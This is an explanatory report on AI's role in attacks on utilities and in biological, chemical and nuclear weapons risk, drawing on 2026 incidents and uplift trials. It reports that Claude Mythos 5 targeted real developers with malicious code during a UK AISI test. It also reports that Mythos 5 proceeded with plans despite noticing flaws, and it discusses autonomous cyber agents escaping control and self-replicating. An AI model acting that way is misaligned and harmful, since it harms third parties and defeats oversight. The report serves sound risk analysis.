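Officials and researchers link most of the year's known attacks on utilities to Iran, which was at war with the United States in July. Help Net Security reports that since at least March, federal agencies had been tracking a group they believe to be affiliated with Iran as it targeted controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The group copied files from the devices and falsified data on operators' screens, and it did not need any newly discovered flaw to do so.

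Cyberattacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota in late July, CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reported that week. The state's IT agency dated the attacks to 26 and 27 July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Minnesota sees over 30 municipal water systems hacked, officials suspect Iran*. By early August, at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

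The physical harm was small. There was no indication that Minnesota's water had become unsafe to drink, according to SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). Across the wider wave of attacks, hackers altered the water pressure in some towns and officials issued boil-water advisories as a precaution (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). Investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible for the Minnesota attack, but a government memo to water companies mentioned Iran without offering direct evidence of its involvement (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*).

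The evidence that AI played a part in these attacks is circumstantial. It comes mainly from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a warning that the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued on 19 August 2026. The agencies state as fact that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of controllers in the United States, but say only that the purpose was "likely" long-term reconnaissance to prepare for disrupting infrastructure later. They describe damage only as a possibility and report no outage or injury. They also say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but give no measurement and do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

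Greig (2026) points out in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the advisory does not attribute the activity to anyone. Sabin notes that the type of device it covers played a key role in the water attacks, which makes a connection plausible, but the agencies did not say that the July attackers had used the AI-generated scripts. Minnesota is therefore not a proven AI attack, though the advisory is not speculation about the future either, since the agencies were describing hackers already at work. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that reconnaissance of this kind is the first half of a disruptive operation and that the second half takes little effort. The Ukrainian attacks suggest that turning the lights off may well be easy by then, but that keeping them off is harder.

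A power plant in Britain apparently suffered the longest disruption of the year. The Telegraph reported on 22 August that Iran-backed hackers had broken in and prompted a four-day shutdown, around the time the American water attacks began. According to Sabin, the newspaper also said the country's wider power supply was unaffected. The type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached remained unclear. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Nobody has publicly established that AI played any part in the British attack.

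On 30 November the security company Palo Alto Networks described a new campaign against water and energy companies in both countries by CyberAv3ngers, a group that government and private experts have linked to Iran. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that the group had moved from defacing ordinary monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. This is more serious than defacing more screens, because safety systems are one of the main safeguards that keep an intrusion from causing an explosion or wrecking a machine. However, the change of target is not evidence that the group used AI, and attackers have targeted safety systems without it before.

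### Military cyber agents

People seem to have directed all of these attacks. Dubber and Lazar worry about an attack that nobody directs, in which a state builds an autonomous cyber weapon and loses control of it. They argue that states would want such a weapon not only for coercion but also because it could serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. They expect this to appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

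In their account, the danger comes mainly from copying. A rogue drone runs out of fuel, but software with copies in many countries could rebuild whatever defenders delete, and defenders could never be certain that they had found every copy. The weapon might escape after a state used it, or escape from the laboratory before then. A milder version of a laboratory escape has since occurred. During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A developer rejected the malicious code the model had submitted, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI then scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar unnoticed behaviour.

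Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that such agents would be too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that software can interpret computer networks much more easily than a battlefield, and that the NotPetya worm was costly even though it could not adapt. The second is that models are so large that defenders would spot the copies moving. They point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody detected in time. The third proposes an international ban, but they argue that states could not verify compliance and that leaked code spreads more easily than uranium.

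Those replies make a persistent, expensive rogue agent believable, but they are weaker evidence for a long loss of power or water. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed such a weapon. They thought existing AI tools could already carry out every stage of a cyberattack more or less alone except the last, in which the attacker does the intended damage, and they expected better planning software to close that gap. In an attack on infrastructure, specialised equipment, safety systems and manual operation make that last stage harder. Their worked example doesn't test those barriers, because its target is an election commission's records.

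A better argument for their conclusion is that AI agents could attack many plants at once. Human attackers have to study plants a few at a time, which limits how much they can break at once. A thousand copies of a competent agent could study a thousand plants in parallel, whether a government had lost control of them or was directing every one. If they then struck together, utilities could not lend each other repair crews as they do after a storm. No one knows whether any agent is competent enough to do this, and the tests so far cannot settle it.

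### Old weaknesses, exploited faster

The security experts who spoke to Sabin in August said that AI saves hackers time and expertise but is not fundamentally changing how they get into these systems. Attackers who once had to buy a device or study its manuals can now ask a model. Nearly all of these experts work for companies that sell security products and would gain from describing AI as a revolution in hacking, which makes their restraint more credible. According to the SANS Institute, speakers at a SANS conference on industrial security said that many problems in the field come from systems that work exactly as their designers intended, rather than from sophisticated attacks or unknown flaws.

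This view fits the incidents of 2026 better than Dubber and Lazar's does. It is only partly reassuring, because so much equipment is neglected. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, many of them poorly defended, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. In the formula for expected harm, AI raises the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, while the harm per success stays small. Even hundreds of boil-water notices would not equal the harm of a region losing water for a month. Attacks would cause harm on that scale if attackers also learned to break equipment or keep staff from running it by hand, so the reports of sabotaged safety computers deserve more attention than the number of towns affected.

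The remedies are similarly routine. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA tell operators to identify the controllers they own, take them off the public internet, update them and restrict access. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks so that an intruder in a water plant cannot reach the power supply, and keeping the means to run essential equipment by hand. Manual operation helps no matter who or what is attacking, which is useful when nobody can say how much of an attack AI was responsible for.

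### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI as well. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. The effort cost more than $100 million and aimed to "secure the world's most critical software", according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mythos 5, which followed in June, was also available only by invitation.

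There is some evidence that the approach works. UK AISI spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. But GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, and Axios concluded that the advantage promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI reports that sceptics saw the similar performance of another company's model as a sign that Anthropic might have exaggerated the danger. The later results on the industrial test network are evidence against the sceptics' view of Mythos's capability, but they don't show that it could have shut down a real utility.

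Finding flaws also helps a software company more than it helps a small water utility. The company can send a fix to millions of customers overnight, but the utility may have to interrupt the water supply to update a controller, and it may lack the money and staff to do so. An AI tool that finds 200 more flaws in the utility's systems may therefore not make anyone safer.

Some newer programmes aim to lower costs or provide resources for the people who run these systems. In October 2026 Sabin listed Anthropic's critical infrastructure programme among them, alongside efforts by the White House and security organisations. The programmes are voluntary and too recent to judge by results. During the Biden administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it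 in court.

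## Biological weapons

Biological weapons usually rank as the gravest of the scenarios, mainly because a contagious disease can harm people who were nowhere near its release. If every infected person infects two more, a single first case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infections alone. A cyberattack on a water company, by contrast, harms the people who depend on that company. An attack with an agent that doesn't pass from person to person is closer to a poisoning, because it harms only the people it reaches directly.

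Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds a second reason, which is that laboratory equipment and supplies have become cheaper and more standardised, reducing some of the practical obstacles to making biological weapons. Every safety framework that frontier developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Anthropic nonetheless describes the danger as unlikely but severe, and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about how large it is.

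### The record of past attacks

Terrorists and criminals have killed very few people with biological weapons. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated food in local restaurants, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. In autumn 2001 someone posted contaminated letters to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Governments' biological weapons programmes have killed far more. The Japanese army's biological attacks on China before and during the Second World War killed at least thousands of people, and by some estimates hundreds of thousands. An accidental release from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed at least 66.

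One explanation for the small death tolls outside government programmes is that biological weapons are too hard to develop. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of state and terrorist programmes, argues that even well-funded teams struggled because expertise was hard to pass on and managers often made this worse. Another explanation is that hardly anyone wants to use such weapons. Most violent groups have political aims and supporters to keep, and a contagious disease would kill their own people too. The first explanation leaves more room for AI to raise the risk, because AI can supply skill much more easily than motive. If the second is right, AI matters mainly by making an attack look feasible to people who would never have considered it.

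Both have some support. The Oregon group wanted to make people ill rather than kill them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 letters was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. With so few cases, nobody can say how many people would try if the work became easier.

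### Information or hands-on skill?

If skill is the obstacle, AI matters only if a language model can teach it. Sceptics doubt that it can, because much laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced biologist may see at a glance that a sample looks wrong without being able to explain how.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this barrier is overrated. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that designs tests of AI models' biological abilities. They object that people use one term for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to carry out a documented procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure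 to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so many people already have the basic skills.

The assessment depends mainly on which of these skills an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic ones. Defending that claim fully in public would reveal which route to choose, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. If a determined beginner can learn the necessary skills from videos and practice, the overall risk is higher than sceptics think, but AI may add less to it.

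Some know-how counts as tacit only because experts could write it down but haven't, or have done so somewhere obscure. A model trained on those obscure sources can supply what they contain. Anthropic also argues that a model can help someone work through a problem as it happens, which a website full of contradictory advice cannot. Neither kind of help does much for skills that depend on muscle memory.

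### The planning studies of early 2024

The first well-known controlled studies looked only at planning. In one that RAND published in January 2024, 12 teams of three spent up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from 2023. Judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, and thought all of them had serious flaws. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The teams used ordinary versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so RAND was measuring the models and their safeguards together.

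In the same month, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' and students' answers by 0.88 and 0.25 points respectively, and their completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people in each arm, a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The experts also gained more than the students, contrary to the assumption that AI helps beginners most.

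### Better scores in 2025

In April 2025 SecureBio and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in the virology laboratory. Each question offers several statements, and the test-taker must pick every correct one and no others. Virologists tested in their own specialities averaged about 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of the time outperformed 94% of them. The experts' average is low largely because the marking is strict. With six statements, a person guessing at random would be right about once in 64 questions.

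*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish, because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Scores from different developers may not be comparable, because 172 of the full test's 279 questions require images and some developers leave those out.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many questions in biology tests no longer help to tell newer models apart. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk, so an average score can stay flat even as models improve at them.

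Anthropic's 2025 trial again tested planning, giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Plans written with Claude also contained substantially fewer critical failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records that each group had only 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no comparable trial at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

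The gap is much larger than in the 2024 studies, plausibly because models have improved. But language models are also good at writing thorough documents, which score well under a detailed marking scheme. Anthropic reported that even the best plan in an earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people did fairly basic biology, with or without Claude. Claude made no visible difference, and both groups did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a similar test with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. The difference was again too small to be statistically significant.

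*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for Active Site, a research non-profit. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. The researchers used low-risk materials and set goals without giving instructions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

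Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 people) | 7% (5 people) |

The last row was the main measure, and it shows no benefit from AI. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, although the first core task came close. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without it, which was a statistically significant difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

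Both sides of the tacit-knowledge dispute can cite this trial. It was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about a moderate one. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold effect with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, and an effect that size is well above the plausible range.

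The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so even the few who completed all three core tasks had not shown that they could carry out a real project from start to finish. However, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at the first core task, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Some hands-on skills are evidently easier to learn alone than sceptics assumed.

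### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many people read the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this interpretation in November by reviewing the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the second core task, in which participants had to choose the right parts and method at a computer before doing anything by hand.

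The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task. That made it look as though laboratory work had defeated the other 44. But many of the 56 had asked for several parts, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. The 77 people in fact divide like this:

- 17 never requested any materials.
- 31 made their last attempt with the wrong parts or the wrong method.
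- 17 had a workable plan but did not succeed in the laboratory.
- 12 succeeded.

Among the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. This probably overstates how well beginners in general would do with such a plan, since the people who got the plan right may also have been the most able. Even so, the models often gave wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill, and better models can fix that. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

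### Novices at a computer

In the same month as the laboratory trial, Zhang and colleagues published results that seem to contradict it. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program and did longer coding and design tasks, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

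With AI, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4 times as high. The reported "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the difference. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. Novices using AI also beat experts on a test about human pathogens, by 41% to 31%, but did worse than them on one about molecular biology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favour the novices if they took longer.

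AI gave no advantage on one long design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. They think this meant participants had to read information rather than search for it, which suggests that much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from helping people find the right information. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

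Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices checked the models' answers but did not know enough biology to tell when to overrule them.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly work. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a test that leaves out explicitly hazardous material contains many questions that a well-designed safeguard should let through.

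### Why the results point in different directions

The two trials published in February 2026 used nearly the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain why only one trial found a large effect.

A correct answer is all that a computer-based test requires, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry it out, and one failed step can ruin all the others. Suppose a project has three steps, and AI raises the chance of success from 80% to 95% on each of two but leaves the third, a difficult manual step, at 10%. The chance of completing the project rises only from 6.4% to 9%. A trial with 76 people in each group would almost certainly fail to detect that improvement.

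Experts also write the test questions, so the model receives a clear description of the problem in the right technical language. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture, and people who used the models more did no better on the first core task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model, presumably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

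Professional scientists seem to face the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found researchers using AI a great deal but getting less help from it in the laboratory. Beginners' poor questions are therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

### The models of 2026

Developers have since released much stronger models, and the evidence about them comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic's tests have moved from beginners towards trained people. In a virology planning trial, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card (the developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks).

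In June 2026, Anthropic described several exercises with Claude Mythos 5. In one, five teams worked on scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model on most steps, but the least on acquiring and producing an agent, where physical work matters most. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

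In another exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without such a specialist beat all the pairs with one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but no pair worked without AI, so nobody measured how large the advantage would have been. With three pairs on each side, luck could also have decided the order.

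The reviewers also found serious weaknesses. Mythos 5 tended to produce overcomplicated designs and optimistic timetables, sometimes went ahead with a plan after noticing a flaw in it, and rarely came up with anything new. It scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about the same as Mythos Preview, so the change seen in the exercises with people did not show up in the test scores. Anthropic could not check whether any of the biological designs would work.

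In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 it sells to the public with extra safeguards, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company thought the model could give a malicious person abilities they would not find anywhere else. This is a much stronger claim than Anthropic made in 2025, when it said only that it could not rule out such help. But the claim is based on planning exercises and expert opinion, and no one has yet published an equivalent of the eight-week laboratory trial for any model of this generation.

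There also seems to be no published laboratory trial with people who already have some training. This is a serious gap because such people, though far fewer than beginners, start much closer to being dangerous. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions and spot more of the errors, and there were hints in the 2024 OpenAI study that such people gain more.

### Biological design tools

The risk also involves *biological design tools*, which are AI models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, instead of mainly on text. They predict how a biological molecule will behave or propose new ones, and drug researchers use them constantly. They might help a trained biologist make something that does not exist in nature, which would make a successful attack more harmful. Chatbots might instead increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, by helping beginners reach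 the level of a trained biologist.

In March 2025 the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* concluded that the AI tools of the time could design relatively simple things, such as individual molecules, but could not design a new virus. It also found that they had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Scientists lacked the data to train tools that could do better. The report noted a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of such tools.

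In September 2025, about six months after that assessment, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. The part of the assessment that said AI cannot design a working virus is therefore no longer true. The result does not show that anyone can design a human pathogen with AI. The researchers started from a known virus, the developers of the underlying models had deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and a virus that infects people is much harder to design.

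General-purpose models have also learned to do some of this work. Design tools used to be hard for non-specialists to operate, which offered some protection. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* found that AI agents could use protein-design tools effectively, though inconsistently. By June 2026, Mythos 5 was designing unfamiliar genetic sequences better than three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. The task was harmless and had a clear score, and Anthropic regards success at it as necessary but not sufficient for designing anything dangerous.

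An attacker with a design still has to make it and find out whether it works, as the Congressional Research Service points out in a briefing for the US Congress. Companies that manufacture DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is one of the few points where defenders can stop an attacker who already has a good design. A later version of the briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, cites a warning from the US standards agency NIST that current screening tools might miss some new sequences designed by AI.

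### Do company tests measure the real risk?

Shortly after Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) whether tests like Anthropic's could support such decisions. They argued that knowledge tests do not capture the physical skill needed to carry out a procedure, a point Hong and colleagues take up. Peppin and colleagues had gone further in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), judging the existing studies immature and often speculative and finding no evidence of an immediate risk from the models then available.

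Some of the criticism still applies in 2026. Companies choose their own tests, keep many details secret and often rely on small groups. The experts who guided Mythos 5 towards attack scenarios graded the feasibility of those scenarios themselves, although outside specialists also reviewed the model. Being unable to rule out a danger is also not evidence that it exists, because a company with weak tests can rule out almost nothing.

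Anthropic concedes that written plans are an imperfect stand-in for a real attack. It argues that the trials show AI could plausibly help a non-expert attacker, and that the possible harm is bad enough to justify acting on plausibility. Secrecy is also partly unavoidable, because a detailed account of what a model got right would help an attacker. Trials with beginners can also underestimate what a more skilled user could achieve with the same model, because beginners may get less out of it than it can give, as they did in both trials from February 2026.

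These arguments are a better reason for caution than for any particular estimate of risk. Newer tests use practical work to help close this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy figures in published papers leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. The tasks should give a better idea of whether a model can interpret a failed experiment, but not of whether a beginner could then repeat the experiment successfully.

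There is little evidence from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). According to the Congressional Research Service, the scientists got around the company's safeguards, including restrictions on where people can use its models. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant any harm. The cases show that the safeguards can fail against trained people, but they provide little evidence about terrorists.

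Further laboratory trials would resolve more of this uncertainty than further question sets. Time is a bigger obstacle to running such trials than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and by the time they published the results, developers had replaced the models tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions.

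## Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Laws and company policies often group biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, but attackers face different obstacles with each type. A chatbot can explain how something works but can't supply uranium or a factory, so it adds more danger the more an attacker is held back by a lack of knowledge.

Unlike a contagious disease, which can go on multiplying after an attack, a chemical cloud thins out. Radioactive contamination may drift a long way but doesn't reproduce.

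| Weapon | Main obstacles for an attacker | Does the harm spread by itself? | How much information alone could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Laboratory skill | Yes, if the disease is contagious | A lot |
| Chemical | Reliable production and delivery | No | A moderate amount, mostly to people with training |
| Nuclear | Special material and the industry needed to make it | No | Little to a terrorist group, more to a state |
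| Radiological | Strongly radioactive material | No | Very little |

The last column is a rough judgement about advice from an AI system. That judgement would change if an AI system could run a laboratory or a factory without people.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Most of the injuries were mild, but enough were serious that the attack would probably have exceeded SB 53's threshold of 50 people dead or seriously injured. The cult had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994.

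Hardly any terrorist group has been better equipped than Aum, which had trained chemists, its own laboratories, several years to work and, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2004, bombers who needed no scientists killed about 190 people with ten ordinary bombs on commuter trains in Madrid, more than 14 times as many as died in Aum's Tokyo attack.

The cult's large production plant never worked properly. The cult made the sarin for the Tokyo attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, so the product was impure, and its members had only a crude way of releasing it. Better advice might have helped with some of these technical failures, but it would not have removed the need for secrecy or stopped the police from closing in.

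Aum had even less success with biological weapons, which it tried first. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, and its biological attacks that year went unnoticed. After another in 1993, some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but no one was hurt, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult's weapons programmes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The researchers interviewed key members, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Danzig said the cult did better with chemical weapons because growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while people with suitable training can make a chemical weapon by following written instructions, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

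If Danzig is right, information matters a good deal in chemistry, but a trained chemist can already get much of it from textbooks. Beyond that, a model would help mainly in working out why the instructions failed, which would have been valuable to Aum.

The Aum Shinrikyo cult also wanted a nuclear weapon but never came close to building one. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats both the nuclear and chemical programmes as complex engineering projects.

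After the Tokyo attack, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions roughly 25 years after Aum's attacks, long after the deadlines had passed without such an event. States have killed far more people with chemical weapons than terrorists have. The Iraqi government killed thousands in its 1988 attack on the town of Halabja, but it had an air force and an established weapons programme.

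### The 40,000 molecules

A well-known experiment suggests that AI could design new chemical weapons in an afternoon. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, had agreed to speak at a Swiss conference about the misuse of AI. Its software normally proposes molecules that might work as medicines and marks them down if they are likely to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead.

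Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that drug discovery software running on a 2015 computer listed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers found this disturbing. They did not narrow down the list or make any of the molecules.

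The list therefore consists of predictions. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, calls the molecules "highly toxic", which overstates the evidence. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, more carefully describes the experiment as showing how easily someone could redirect the software, not that any particular new molecule was poisonous. Even a toxic molecule may be too hard to make, too unstable to store or too difficult to spread.

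If 99% of the candidates failed for one of these reasons, 400 usable poisons would remain. Even these would add little to the threat, because an attacker needs only one poison and can choose from those that chemists already know. von Csefalvay (2022) made this objection in *A different shade of grey*, soon after the paper appeared. Aum's history supports the point. Chemists had discovered sarin in 1938, but the cult struggled to make and use it.

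New molecules might be more useful to a government with experienced chemists and working factories. US intelligence agencies found in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. Anthropic has warned that frontier models could speed up such programmes.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up their development.

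The researchers proposed controlled access to such software, a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethics training. They also worried about weak checks at companies that make molecules to order. Stronger checks at these companies would probably do more good than controls on the software. The team used public data and an old computer, so a competent programmer could build something similar, but every new molecule still has to be manufactured somewhere.

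### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs *fissile material*, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making it takes large industrial plants that are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 80% of its budget on the sites that produced the material and about 4% on the laboratory that designed the weapons.

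For decades, designing a nuclear weapon has been a smaller obstacle than obtaining the material for it. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a repost of a WIRED article, makes a similar point about AI, saying that the original science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. Governments and international inspectors therefore concentrate on guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

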